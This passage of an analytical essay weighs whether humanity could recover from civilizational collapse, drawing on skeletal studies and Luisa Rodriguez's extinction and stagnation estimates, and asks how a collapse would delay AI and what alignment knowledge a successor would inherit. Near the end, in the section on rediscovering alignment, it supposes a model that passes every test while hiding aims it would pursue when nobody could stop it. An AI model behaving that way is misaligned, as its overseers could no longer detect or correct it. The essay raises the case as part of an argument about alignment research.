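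The largest study of Roman skeletons gives some support to both sides. *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019) used data on about 10,000 individuals and found that health got worse as population grew, even though wages and diets were improving. It attributes the decline to disease, which spread more easily through crowded towns and along busy trade routes. On this account, Roman prosperity did damage health, but landlords and tax collectors were not the main cause.

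The dates in Jongman and colleagues' study also weaken the idea that the end of Roman rule brought relief. They find that health declined until the first century AD and then improved, starting more than 300 years before the western empire fell. If so, the fall can't have caused all of the improvement. Devereaux also doubts that the skeletons are a representative sample. Rich Romans often cremated their dead, so the best-fed people may be missing from the Roman skeletons but present in the earlier and later ones. Jongman and colleagues considered this and thought the effect was too small to explain the pattern, but Devereaux disagrees.

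Skeletons are hard to interpret. *Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England*, a study of people who lived between about 1000 and 1540, looked for signs of severe childhood hunger in their teeth. Among those who died before the age of 30, people with these signs tended to live longer than the others, but among those who died at 30 or older, they tended to die sooner. A cemetery with many such adults might mean that times were hard, or that more hungry children were surviving to adulthood.

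Changes of rule could also leave people worse off. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* estimates how many more years a 20-year-old in that Greek city could expect to live. The estimate is about 22 years for the Roman period, 20 to 21 for the Byzantine centuries, and under 13 after Byzantine rule ended. Evidence from one city's cemeteries can't show how the fall of empires generally affected people, but it is a reason not to assume that the fall of a state was good for its subjects.

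Part of the disagreement is about whom to count. A slave in a Spanish mine might have gained from the fall of Rome even if most free farmers lost by it, and an average over both groups would hide this. Averages taken after a disaster also leave out the people it killed. If a third of a village dies and the rest divide up its fields, the survivors eat better, as they did after the Black Death, and their skeletons look healthier.

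Kemp accepts some of this. Jehn summarises him as saying that Rome's fall was quite bad for much of the population, because whole regions had specialised and could no longer trade for what they needed. He also doesn't think a collapse today would be a relief, since modern weapons are far deadlier and a tightly connected world economy has no simpler level to fall back to.

Even where collapse brought relief, it helped the people who lived through it, not those who rebuilt centuries later. For example, a farmer's freedom from taxes in the year 600 had no influence on how his descendants handled gunpowder.

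### Where the comparison breaks down

Every society in these cases had neighbours. The Greeks got their alphabet from the Phoenicians, and medieval scholars in western Europe recovered much of Greek science and medicine from Arabic translations. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have no neighbours to learn from unless some region, such as New Zealand, came through well enough to teach them.

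But neighbours can also prevent a recovery. In parts of the Americas, up to 90 per cent of the people died after Europeans arrived, and according to Jehn's summary, violent oppression kept the population low for centuries. Survivors of a worldwide collapse might have no intact empire to conquer them. That would be an advantage over some past societies, though it probably wouldn't make up for having nobody to learn from.

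All the cases also came before industrialisation, when most people grew food and could keep growing it without a government. According to Jehn's earlier review, roughly 50 to 80 per cent of people in pre-industrial societies worked in farming. A Roman villager who could no longer buy good tableware could still eat, but a modern city can't feed itself if supplies of diesel and fertiliser stop. In 2011, floods in Thailand closed factories on several continents because companies held so little stock of parts such as hard drives. On the other hand, survivors today would know about germs, vaccination and crop breeding, which no Roman did. A modern collapse could therefore be deeper than the old ones, but recovery from any given depth could be faster.

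The surviving evidence probably makes recovery look more common than it was. Kemp left 30 societies out of his dataset, the largest list of how states end, because their dates were too uncertain or because he couldn't tell whether they had been states. They include the Maya, Minoan Crete, Rapa Nui (Easter Island) and the Indus Valley civilisation. The Indus cities began to empty around 1900 BC, and nobody can read their script. The next large cities in northern India grew up more than a thousand years later, mostly in a different river valley, which makes this one of the slowest recoveries known.

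Riris and colleagues also left out some societies, but these were in regions where earlier studies had found no downturns, so their sample may make decline look more common than it was. The sample is also not much help in studying the worst outcomes. A group that died out leaves a few hearths and no later traces, and if other people then moved into the same valley, the radiocarbon index would rise again and look like a recovery. Counting known recoveries therefore tends to overstate how often the people who suffered a collapse rebuilt, and an estimate of x based on that count will be too low.

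## Whether industrial society could be rebuilt

A figure for x can't be taken from history, so estimating it means working through what survivors would need to do. They would have to live through the first years without industry, secure a lasting food supply, preserve enough knowledge, and then find the fuel and metal for factories and power stations. Failure at any of these steps could leave humanity extinct or permanently poor.

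Luisa Rodriguez has probably spent more time on this question than anyone else. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), she estimated how likely each of three hypothetical catastrophes was to cause human extinction within about a generation. She gave her estimates in phrases such as "very unlikely", and *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) quotes the numbers she attached to these phrases.

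| Immediate deaths | Other damage | Survivors | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 4 billion | below 0.01% |
| 90% | wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | 800 million | 1–10% |
| 99.99% | wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | 800,000 | 10–30% |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. She calls the analysis a first step and says she spent at most ten hours on any part of it.

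### The first years

At first, people would live on what was already in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez calls the time this lasts the *grace period*, a term from Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding a technological society from scratch. In 2020 she estimated that if half the world's people died and industry stopped everywhere, supplies would last the other four billion several months to a year. In a later interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said they would last a couple of weeks at most. If 99 per cent of people died, the food could last for years.

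On either estimate, most of the four billion would die. Rodriguez expects people to fight over food until there is enough for those still alive, and in her worked example only 10 to 100 million survive. So the chance of extinction can be below 0.01 per cent even if about 99 per cent of humanity dies. Rodriguez doubts, however, that losing half the population would bring down industry everywhere.

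Once the stores ran out, survivors would have to produce their own food. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez thinks at least a tenth of them could carry on without industrial supplies. City-dwellers would find it harder. Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures pass on skills, has described well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In Australia, for example, eating a plant called nardoo slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless the plant is prepared by a long method that is hard to guess. Rodriguez searched a best-selling survival handbook for the facts that would have saved these expeditions, and found nearly all of them or a close substitute. People would still have to practise what they read, but some would have time to do so during the grace period.

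A nuclear winter would make farming much harder. In the models Rodriguez uses, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C and the Southern Hemisphere by 5 to 10°C, and she expects the cold to last ten years at most. Farming would probably still be possible in New Zealand and Australia, and perhaps in parts of South America and Central Africa. She expects somebody to survive in large part because the effects would be so uneven. If a disaster leaves any survivors, it has probably hit some places much less hard than others, and most survivors will be in those places.

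### Scattered groups

Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could safely repopulate the world at between 100 and 1,000 people, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group would suffer more inherited disease but wouldn't necessarily die out. Ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

Even 800,000 survivors might be in trouble if they lived in 80,000 bands of ten. If the bands were spaced evenly over the world's land, each would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. This ignores seas and mountains, which would make meeting harder, but it also ignores that people would gather at rivers, along roads and in cities with things to scavenge. Rodriguez thinks it extremely likely that some groups would grow large enough within a generation. Her main worry is that fear of infection might keep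 them apart.

Rodriguez also calculates the probability that every group dies out, which is qⁿ if there are n groups and each has an independent probability q of dying out. For 800 groups of 1,000 people, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the result is about 1 in 3,000. For 80 groups of 10,000 with the same chance, it is 45 per cent. Rodriguez would put the risk to a group of 10,000 at 90 per cent at most, which lowers the result to about 1 in 5,000, though she accepts that a reasonable person might choose 99 per cent.

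These low figures depend on the groups' fates being independent. Suppose there is also a probability c that something, such as a persistent disease, kills every group. The chance of extinction becomes c + (1 − c)qⁿ, which can't fall below c however many groups there are. With c at 5 per cent, the risk to the 800 groups rises from 1 in 3,000 to just over 5 per cent. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked, and her overall estimate of 10 to 30 per cent is easily high enough to allow for this.

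### Books and lost skills

*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (Rodriguez, 2022) discusses the next stage. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020. When she released it, she warned that parts were probably substantially wrong and that she had come to think its conclusion too optimistic.

To have factories, a society needs farmers who can feed other people. Drawing on Dartnell, Rodriguez argues that crop rotation, manure, wood ash for potassium, crushed bones for phosphorus and simple machines such as seed drills would bring survivors close to the level of Britain after its agricultural revolution, with each farm worker supporting five other people. Survivors would also know about germs. Boiled water, latrines, soap, and a mixture of sugar, salt and water for people with diarrhoea would prevent many of the deaths that kept earlier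 populations small.

Populations can recover quickly. In her interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez calculated that humanity would recover from a 90 per cent loss in about a century at the fastest growth rate on record, about 2.2 per cent a year in the 1960s. At the slower rate of early farming societies, it would take about 240 years. Recovering from a 99.99 per cent loss at those rates would take four to ten centuries, so OscarD's laboratory would be very unlikely to open in 2300 after a catastrophe that severe.

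Survivors would also have books. The draft counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 900,000 in countries without nuclear weapons. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions, where paper could last for centuries, and that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Soon after the first atomic bombs, Harvard's president asked his chief librarian what it would take to microfilm the record of civilisation and bury copies around the country. The librarian sketched a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because they thought libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway.

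But people have sometimes lost useful skills while they still had examples of the finished product. Islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. Europeans mostly stopped building in concrete for well over a thousand years, although the Pantheon was still standing. Rodriguez replies that these societies did not have modern libraries. This answers the canoe example but works less well for concrete, since the Roman architect Vitruvius had described how to make it and medieval monks copied his book. For centuries, hardly anyone had the money, the materials and a reason to follow his instructions.

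Small populations can also lose skills through imperfect copying, which Henrich compares to photocopying. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher. In a large population a few will be better, and others can learn from them, but a small population may have nobody who matches the teacher, so the skill gets worse with each generation. Books help least with the parts of a skill that people usually learn by watching, such as judging the heat of a furnace. Much of medicine and experimental science is also learned this way.

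Beckstead suggests in a GiveWell post that scientific progress may similarly depend on experienced scientists, students willing to learn from them, inventors who can apply the results, and supportive institutions. Only a limited number of places are strong in science today. If a catastrophe hit those places hardest, he thinks progress might stall for decades or fall back to pre-industrial rates. This is a bigger problem for advancing beyond today's technology than for getting back to it, because survivors could copy old discoveries.

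### Coal, wood and scrap

By the draft's figures, the average American's way of life takes about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year and the average European's about 40,000. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, so a society that wanted to live like today's Europeans would need almost one windmill per person. It could do better with water turbines, and it would need far less energy at first. But making steel, brick and cement also takes intense heat, which increasingly came from coal in the first Industrial Revolution.

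Rodriguez argues that a successor could still reach large amounts of coal, even though people mine the easiest coal first and would leave it with worse seams than eighteenth-century Britain had. A single American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's entire output in 1850. Because it is a surface mine, people could reach the coal without advanced technology.

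The Wyoming mine's 2018 output shows that plenty of coal was still within reach, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that survivors could rebuild industry. The mine relies on enormous machines and a working railway to produce that much, while survivors would have shovels and perhaps horses. It is also far from any survivors in New Zealand. And we can't tell from one year's output how much coal will be left if the collapse comes fifty years from now.

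MacAskill is optimistic about recovery overall, but he takes the fuel problem seriously. A video script by A Happier World, summarising his chapter on collapse, warns that easily reached coal is disappearing fast and that without it 80 million survivors would have an "incredibly hard time" industrialising. On this view, leaving coal in the ground would help survivors rebuild industry, which adds to the case for closing coal-fired power stations now.

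Charcoal could replace some of the coal. It burns hotter and more cleanly, and survivors could keep making it as long as they replanted the trees. But growing trees for fuel takes land that could grow food. This would matter less while the population was small and much of today's farmland was empty, and more as the population recovered. Hydropower needs much less land, but it can't heat a blast furnace. Survivors would need electric furnaces, and to build those they would already have to be fairly good at making electrical equipment.

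One commenter on the draft argued that expensive fuel could prevent a successor from industrialising, not just delay it. Before industry, economies grew so slowly that population growth used up nearly all the gains, and most people stayed poor. An economy escapes this trap only when output grows faster than population for a long time. If fuel cost several times what it did in 1800, a successor's economy might never grow fast enough. It might remain a society of farmers for thousands of years, even with electric light in a few river towns.

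Metals are a much smaller problem. A ruined city contains a huge amount of refined iron, copper and aluminium, which survivors could melt down long before they could smelt ore. Wooden houses might last only decades and modern skyscrapers less than a century, but according to the draft, some iron and steel objects could last for thousands of years. Survivors could also salvage tools that were very hard to make the first time. Craftsmen took 200 to 300 years to develop the precise metal screws that machine tools depend on, but anyone who found one good long screw could use it to cut more. In the 1980s, a machinist showed that one person could build a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

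If civilisation collapsed several times, each rebuilding would burn coal and leave less fuel for the next. Phosphorus for fertiliser would also get harder to find. Rodriguez thinks there will be enough for several centuries, but a commenter pointed out that farms lose much of what they use to lakes and seas, where it is hard to recover. People have already mined most of the accessible volcanic sulphur, so survivors would have to extract sulphur from pyrite, which takes more chemistry. Rodriguez thinks natural resources would probably allow one recovery or even a few, but is much less sure that they would allow many.

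### A hotter world

Rodriguez became less optimistic mainly because of long-lasting climate change. She thinks warming could become extreme enough to make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to current levels. Survivors could see no improvement for a hundred generations, whereas a nuclear winter would end once the dust cleared.

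How much this adds to x depends on when the collapse happens. Losing industry would stop most emissions, so survivors of a collapse in the next few years would have a climate close to today's, in which people farm almost everywhere. If the collapse came after another century of heavy coal use, the planet would be hotter and less coal would be left.

### Whether the first Industrial Revolution was a fluke

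People invented farming separately in several parts of the world, all within a few thousand years of the climate settling after the last ice age. This is good evidence that people would invent it again. Industrialisation started only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, but this is not strong evidence that it was a fluke, because ships and books were by then spreading new techniques so quickly that other countries would copy Britain before they could industrialise on their own.

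Some historians think other societies came close to industrialising. Under the Northern Song dynasty, between 960 and 1127, China had blast furnaces, movable-type printing and water-powered textile machinery, and its farm output grew faster than its population. This growth stalled in the thirteenth century, when the Song dynasty fell. Rome had extensive trade, property rights and growing coal production. Some scholars believe a large market is enough to start an industrial revolution. If they are right, Rome and Song China failed to industrialise only because of bad luck.

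Others think Britain had a rare combination of advantages. On one account, high wages and cheap coal gave British employers an unusually strong reason to replace workers with machines. After a collapse, labour would be scarce, so wages would be high, but coal might not be cheap. The Industrial Revolution also looks unlikely on Mokyr's theory about Europe's scientific culture. Christian, however, believes that fossil-fuel use was essentially inevitable, which suggests that industrialisation would have happened eventually.

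The dispute matters less for a successor than it seems, because survivors would know that engines, vaccines and aircraft were possible and would often have diagrams of them. Another commenter on the draft argued that the slow part of history was working out what to invent, and that ancient rulers spent their surplus on monuments because they didn't know what research could do. A city-state that expected cannon in 50 years and bombers in 100 would spend its money differently. The commenter guessed that survivors could get from hunting and gathering to industry in about 200 years.

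Rebuilding industry would probably take survivors longer than it took countries that could buy machines from industrial ones. But thousands of years seems too long, since survivors could read how it was done.

Survivors might also blame technology for the collapse and refuse to rebuild industry. Rodriguez doubts that this would last, because every group would have to keep refusing for as long as humanity existed. She notes that 26 countries have banned genetically modified foods, while others continue to grow them. Enforcing a worldwide ban would probably take modern weapons and surveillance, which a society without industry wouldn't have. General caution about technology is therefore unlikely to prevent a recovery, though the more cautious groups might end up being governed by the less cautious ones.

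### From waiting times to a probability

To estimate the chance of permanent stagnation, Rodriguez first asked how long a farming society would take to industrialise if history started again. She used an exponential distribution, which assumes that the chance of an industrial revolution is the same every year, so that the probability of having had one by year t is

1 − e^(−t/m),

where m is the average wait. Her best guess for m was 10,000 years, which gives a 90 per cent range of about 500 to 30,000 years. In case Britain had been very lucky, she also tried an m of 90,000 years.

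She then estimated how much faster or slower survivors would recover. Leftover machines and scarcer resources together would multiply the speed by 0.5 to 1.5, surviving knowledge by 1.1 to 2, faster population growth by 1.1 to 3, and surviving institutions and values by 5 to 10. Distrust of technology might multiply it by 0.9. Together, these factors would make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster than the first time, taking 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess, or 1,000 to 33,000 years if Britain had been lucky.

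Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. If survivors still had books but no longer believed in experiment, honest government and open markets, the other factors would make recovery from about half as fast as the first time to nine times faster. Her best-guess range would then be roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. In a 2008 book chapter on social collapse, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that recovery would happen within about 20,000 years.

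Finally, Rodriguez estimated the chance that people would survive natural disasters, such as an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption, for long enough to recover. If r is the yearly risk of natural extinction and recovery takes t years, this chance is (1 − r)^t. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that r is below 1 in 870,000. Using that figure, Rodriguez put the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent.

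The result is sensitive to r. *Homo sapiens* has existed for a much shorter time than the genus, so its record alone can't rule out a higher risk. At 1 in 87,000, people who needed 33,000 years would have only about a 68 per cent chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 14,000, which is about the highest rate the record allows, they would have about 9 per cent. (The draft gives 32 per cent for this case, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

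A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes people will industrialise sooner or later unless something kills them first. It therefore doesn't measure the chance that fuel shortages, heat or lost skills would stop them for good, although heat is the main reason Rodriguez became less optimistic. It also counts only natural dangers, whereas Beckstead points out that a society whose science had stalled could still use and spread the weapons it inherited.

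### How large x might be

MacAskill puts the chance of recovery after 99.9 per cent of people die at well over 95 per cent, which implies that x is less than 5 per cent. As A Happier World summarises his reasoning, even if 99 per cent of people died, 80 million would remain, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, and they would have tools, buildings and libraries that nobody had then. Some would probably be engineers and chemists. The script also cites Hiroshima, where a bank reopened within days of the bomb and the population recovered within a decade. But Hiroshima could get supplies from the rest of Japan, so its recovery is very weak evidence about a collapse with no outside help.

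Beckstead is much less confident, and thinks full recovery is "significantly more likely than not". But he was including the return of social progress, while x covers only technology and survival, so he might accept a far lower x than his wording suggests. The commenter on Rodriguez's draft who warned about expensive fuel put the loss of humanity's long-term potential from these catastrophes at around 10 per cent, but that estimate also covers more than x, because it includes the danger of worse values getting locked into AI.

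Haydn Belfield reaches a similar view in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", his chapter in *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment under the video script, he summarised the chapter as finding that extinction and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely but cannot be ruled out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world.

The war in OscarD's scenario kills nearly 90 per cent of people and causes a nuclear winter, so it resembles the case in the second row of Rodriguez's table. Combining her 1 to 10 per cent chance of extinction with the draft's 0.01 to 3 per cent chance of dying out later gives an x between 1 and 13 per cent. The upper end should probably be somewhat higher, since she now thinks stagnation is more likely. It should be higher still for a war that also released a deadly disease, and lower for a catastrophe that left farms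 and cities intact.

The 5 per cent used to illustrate the break-even calculation falls inside this range, but which end is right matters a lot to anyone fairly optimistic about the present. If p1 is 10 per cent and x is 1 per cent, collapse improves the odds only if the successor's own risk, p2, is below about 9 per cent. If x is instead 13 per cent, no successor could be safe enough. If p1 is 50 per cent, p2 would have to be below 49 per cent when x is 1 per cent and below 43 per cent when x is 13 per cent.

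## How long AI would be delayed and what a successor would inherit

Survivors' descendants who had rebuilt mines, steelworks and a power grid would still lack the chips needed to build advanced AI. The first time, 75 years passed between the first transistor, in 1947, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022, which was well short of advanced AI. A successor could skip many of the discoveries of those years, but it would have to repeat most of the manufacturing.

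Chip manufacturing was probably slower to develop than the algorithms. In 1986, researchers showed how to train neural networks by backpropagation, which adjusts each connection in a network according to how much it contributed to an error. AI companies still train their models this way. But a network trained by backpropagation didn't beat its rivals at recognising photographs by a wide margin until 2012, and training it took two powerful gaming graphics cards. A successor that already knew about backpropagation when it made its first chip would still have to wait for much better chips.

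### Ten years or several centuries

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* classifies surviving civilisations by the technology they still have, from a short-term struggle for survival through preindustrial and industrial societies to a new time of perils. This is more useful than counting deaths for estimating how long AI would be delayed, because a world that had lost its best chip plants would resume AI development much sooner than one that had lost its power stations.

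A war that wrecked the leading chip plants but left most countries with electricity, food and universities might set AI back by ten years. The engineers would still be alive, and data centres would still hold millions of working chips. Companies couldn't train much larger models, but researchers could keep studying existing ones, so alignment research might catch up a little, unless frightened governments took the remaining chips for an AI race. The present civilisation would survive under more strain, so the disaster would change p1, not p2.

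After a setback of a century or more, everyone who had worked on AI would be dead before anyone could build it again. The delays below are rough guesses, based partly on estimates by Rodriguez and Jehn.

| What the collapse destroys | What survivors still have | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leading chip plants | Power, engineers, existing chips and models | 10 to 30 years |
| Industry everywhere | Farming, libraries, scrap metal | 150 to 600 years |
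| Industry, farming and books | Ruins and what people remember | 3,400 to 8,500 years |

The low end of the middle row assumes that population regrows nearly as fast as it has ever grown. The high end adds a century for developing chips to Jehn's 500 years for industrialising. Scarce fuel could make the delay much longer, and Rodriguez's best-guess range for recovery extends to 3,700 years.

### Making chips again

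A modern chip plant takes each silicon wafer through hundreds of steps over about three months, and a speck of dust can spoil the result. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the machines for printing the finest patterns, and it gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. No region could make such chips alone today, and New Zealand, where some of the survivors in OscarD's scenario live, would start with almost none of the supply chain.

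Knowing that such chips are possible is only a limited help in making them. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, started in 2000 with strong state support and could buy chipmaking machines abroad for most of its history, but in 2025 it was still several years behind TSMC. A successor would have no supplier like ASML and no experienced engineers to hire.

A successor wouldn't need the best chips, because older designs can do the same arithmetic with more silicon and electricity. A government that already knew what chips were good for could also pay for them directly, without waiting for calculators, phones and games to create a market. But an advanced chip plant costs billions of dollars, which today's plants can recover because they sell to most of the world. A successor with 200 million people, most of them farmers, might have to become much larger or richer before it could afford one.

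MacAskill doubts that survivors could reuse the old hardware. Capacitors dry out, solder joints crack, and some high-end systems won't run without contacting a licence server that would no longer exist. He may be a little too pessimistic about the first few decades, since hobbyists still run home computers from around 1980, often after replacing the capacitors. But after two centuries without air-conditioning, a data centre would be useful mainly as a source of copper.

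### What happens to the files

A trained AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the 671 billion weights of its R1 model, which take up roughly 700 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. People all over the world keep copies of downloadable models like this one, whereas a company may store its private models in only a few data centres, so downloadable models would be much more likely to survive the first years of a collapse. Someone with a solar panel and a good laptop could ask a small downloadable model about crop diseases or water pumps long after the grid had failed, which might speed up recovery.

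These files might not last for centuries. MacAskill says that consumer solid-state drives may start losing data after a few years without power, because they store each bit as an electric charge that slowly leaks away. The technical sources mostly support this. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* cites an industry standard that requires drives for business use to hold their data for at least three months without power at 40°C. For consumer drives, AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* gives a year at 30°C. These minimums are for a drive that has reached its rated limit of writing, as Dell's *PowerEdge* support page also explains, so a nearly new drive kept cool should hold its data much longer. But none of these sources gives a reason to expect it to last a century.

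Hard drives hold their magnetic data for longer, but their moving parts wear out or seize up. The lifespan of optical discs is hard to predict. The Canadian Conservation Institute's *Longevity of Recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-rays* gives lifespans from a couple of years to more than 200, and the Library of Congress warns that artificial ageing tests provide only a broad estimate. Some discs might therefore still be intact in 2300.

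Surviving tapes, hard disks and optical discs would be no use without machines to read them. Iraci explains in *Caring for audio, video and data recording media* that people could easily rebuild a player for old gramophone records, since it needs little more than a needle. But the machines that read tapes and disks need parts from highly technical factories, and once those machines are gone, the contents are lost even if the tapes and disks are well preserved.

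Iraci was advising museums, which can't build a disc-drive factory. A civilisation close to advanced AI probably could, and one of MacAskill's critics expects it to work hard to decipher old drives because their contents would be so valuable. That seems right, though it would happen late. Survivors could read a library's paper books from the first day, but they couldn't read the discs until somebody had rebuilt lasers and fairly good electronics.

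Another critic argued that no single drive has to last, because data can be copied from device to device indefinitely at almost no cost, much as genes outlive every body that carries them. Solidigm's *App note SSD Data retention* supports the technical part of this argument: flash memory that holds data for one year will hold it indefinitely if someone rewrites it at least once a year. But drives can't reproduce as bodies do, so once the factories had closed, survivors would be copying onto a shrinking stock of old devices. The critic accepted that a severe enough collapse would end the copying, but thought it would take a lot to stop people making computers long enough for that to happen. A ten-year setback probably wouldn't end the copying, but the loss of industry everywhere for centuries would.

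### What would fit in a small book

The best reply to MacAskill is that a successor wouldn't need the files. One participant in the discussion of his essay thought the most important ideas in AI would fit into a small book, if its readers were willing to do a lot of tedious work to implement them. Trained models are much harder to compress. A small downloadable model might have 7 billion weights, which would fill about 4.7 million pages at two characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page. So a successor would probably inherit instructions for training a model, but not a usable model.

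A successor civilisation would also need training data. Today's largest language models learn from trillions of words, mostly taken from the internet, which would be gone. Libraries hold a lot of text, but somebody would have to scan it.

A small book would leave out most of what alignment researchers know only from experience. MacAskill points out that they have learned which training tricks work and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour, and that very few people have this experience. If a collapse killed 90 to 99 per cent of humanity, most of these researchers would die and the rest would be busy finding food. But the same would be true of the people who train the largest models and those who run the most advanced chip plants, so losing these skills would slow down AI as well as alignment.

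### The balance between building and aligning

Another critic thought MacAskill should have asked how much alignment knowledge would survive relative to knowledge of how to build AI, rather than how much would survive in total. On this view, losing every alignment paper but keeping every engineering manual would be worse than losing both.

Suppose a civilisation with its first chips needs 60 years of work to build advanced AI and 80 years to learn how to align it. These numbers are invented, and real research doesn't divide neatly between the two.

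| What the successor inherits | Years to build AI | Years to align it | Dangerous gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 80 | 20 years |
| Three-quarters of both | 15 | 20 | 5 years |
| Three-quarters of building, a quarter of alignment | 15 | 60 | 45 years |

In the last case, the successor knows more than if it had inherited nothing, including about alignment. But it is in more danger, because for 45 years it can build a system it can't control.

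There are good reasons to expect something like the last row. If the collapse comes before advanced AI, nobody will have aligned a superintelligent system, so no archive can contain instructions for doing it. Most alignment research also exists only online, whereas university libraries hold printed textbooks on neural networks and chip design. A successor relying on paper would probably inherit plenty of warnings about AI, because popular books on its dangers have sold widely, but very few methods for aligning it.

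However, the critic who raised the problem of balance then wondered whether keeping the engineering knowledge might be good. If computing power were the main limit on AI, people who already knew how to build it could start useful alignment research much earlier. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could do about a trillion calculations a second. By rough arithmetic, that was enough to train OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, in a few years. A successor that already knew how to train such a model could study language models some 20 years earlier in the development of its computers than the present civilisation did.

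This is an advantage, but the same knowledge would let the successor build dangerous AI with worse chips than it would otherwise need. Whether the successor gained or lost time would depend largely on how fast its chips improved. Researchers might have decades to study weak models if chips improved slowly and steadily, but only a few years if a government spent a large part of its income on a crash programme.

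Knowing that AI is possible would also reduce the extra time that a collapse is supposed to provide. For much of the 1970s and 1990s, many people doubted that neural networks would ever achieve much, and a successor civilisation would have no reason to repeat those doubts. In the earlier example, survivors had 120 years between restoring good institutions and making modern chips. If old manuals and the certainty of a reward let them make the chips 60 years sooner, that gap would shrink to 60 years.

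### Rediscovering alignment

One participant in the discussion of MacAskill's essay thought a successor would probably rediscover alignment methods while working out how to build AI. If so, none of this matters much. The argument is most convincing for methods that make an AI system useful. For example, a model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Rewarding it for helpful answers largely fixes this, and any company trying to sell the model would soon discover that.

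This argument is less convincing for methods that a company can do without. Suppose a model behaves well in every test but has aims it would pursue only when nobody could stop it. Its makers can sell it without looking for those aims, so they have little commercial reason to invent a way of finding them. Inherited research would be most valuable in these cases, but they are also where today's research is least complete.

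How much the lost papers matter therefore depends on how hard alignment is. The earlier invented case gave an 80 per cent chance that alignment was either easy enough for any civilisation to solve or too hard for all of them. The papers could make a difference only in the remaining 20 per cent, and only if they covered something the successor wouldn't have discovered in time by itself.

### Delay through slow decline

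AI could also be delayed without a catastrophe if population fell and research slowed with it. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate in *Terra Incognita* that humanity is now likely having too few children to replace itself, which they say has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. The effect compounds over time, and Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that if Thailand kept its fertility rate of 0.8 children per woman for 200 years, without immigration, its population would fall from 63 million to 2 million.

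The economist Charles Jones worked out what this could do to research. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from a standard model in which people discover ideas and each improvement is harder to find than the last. If A is the stock of knowledge and N is the population, then

growth rate of A = αN^λ / A^β.

The constant α sets how productive people are at research, λ measures how much extra people add to it, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now let population shrink at a steady rate η. Knowledge still grows, but ever more slowly, and it never passes a ceiling of

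A* = A₀[1 + βg/(λη)]^(1/β),

where A₀ is today's stock of knowledge and g is its present growth rate. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears.

If g and η are both 1 per cent a year, income per person levels off at 60 to 90 per cent above today's, depending on β and λ. Jones writes that knowledge would get halfway to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years, but those times fit a population shrinking by 0.5 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, his formula gives about 50 to 75 years. He adds that if people also forgot things at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall.

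Whether this delays AI depends on how much knowledge advanced AI needs. If it needs only a little more than people have now, they will reach it while research is still fairly fast. If it needs more than the ceiling, A*, they won't reach it until population grows again.

Robin Hanson tried to estimate how much research is left. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. Suppose the economy has been doubling every D years and then starts halving every H years. The declining economy will produce a finite total, even over an infinite time. A growing economy of the same starting size would produce that total in T years, where

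T = D × log₂(1 + H/D).

Hanson sets D at about 24 years and H at 60, which makes T about 43. He expects the decline to start in about 30 years, which leaves the world roughly 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. If H is 30 or 120 years instead, that total becomes 58 or 92. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he expects the economy to decline for several centuries, until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and some Orthodox Jews, have repopulated the world. Their descendants would then be the successor civilisation.

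All this delays AI only if AI is slow to arrive. Hanson has said that AGI probably won't arrive until 2150, which looks very late given recent progress. If advanced AI arrives in the next twenty years, population decline won't yet have slowed research much, and machines could then do the work of the missing researchers. Jones lists this use of machines among the reasons his model's predictions could be wrong, along with medical advances that end ageing-related deaths and the growth of high-fertility groups.

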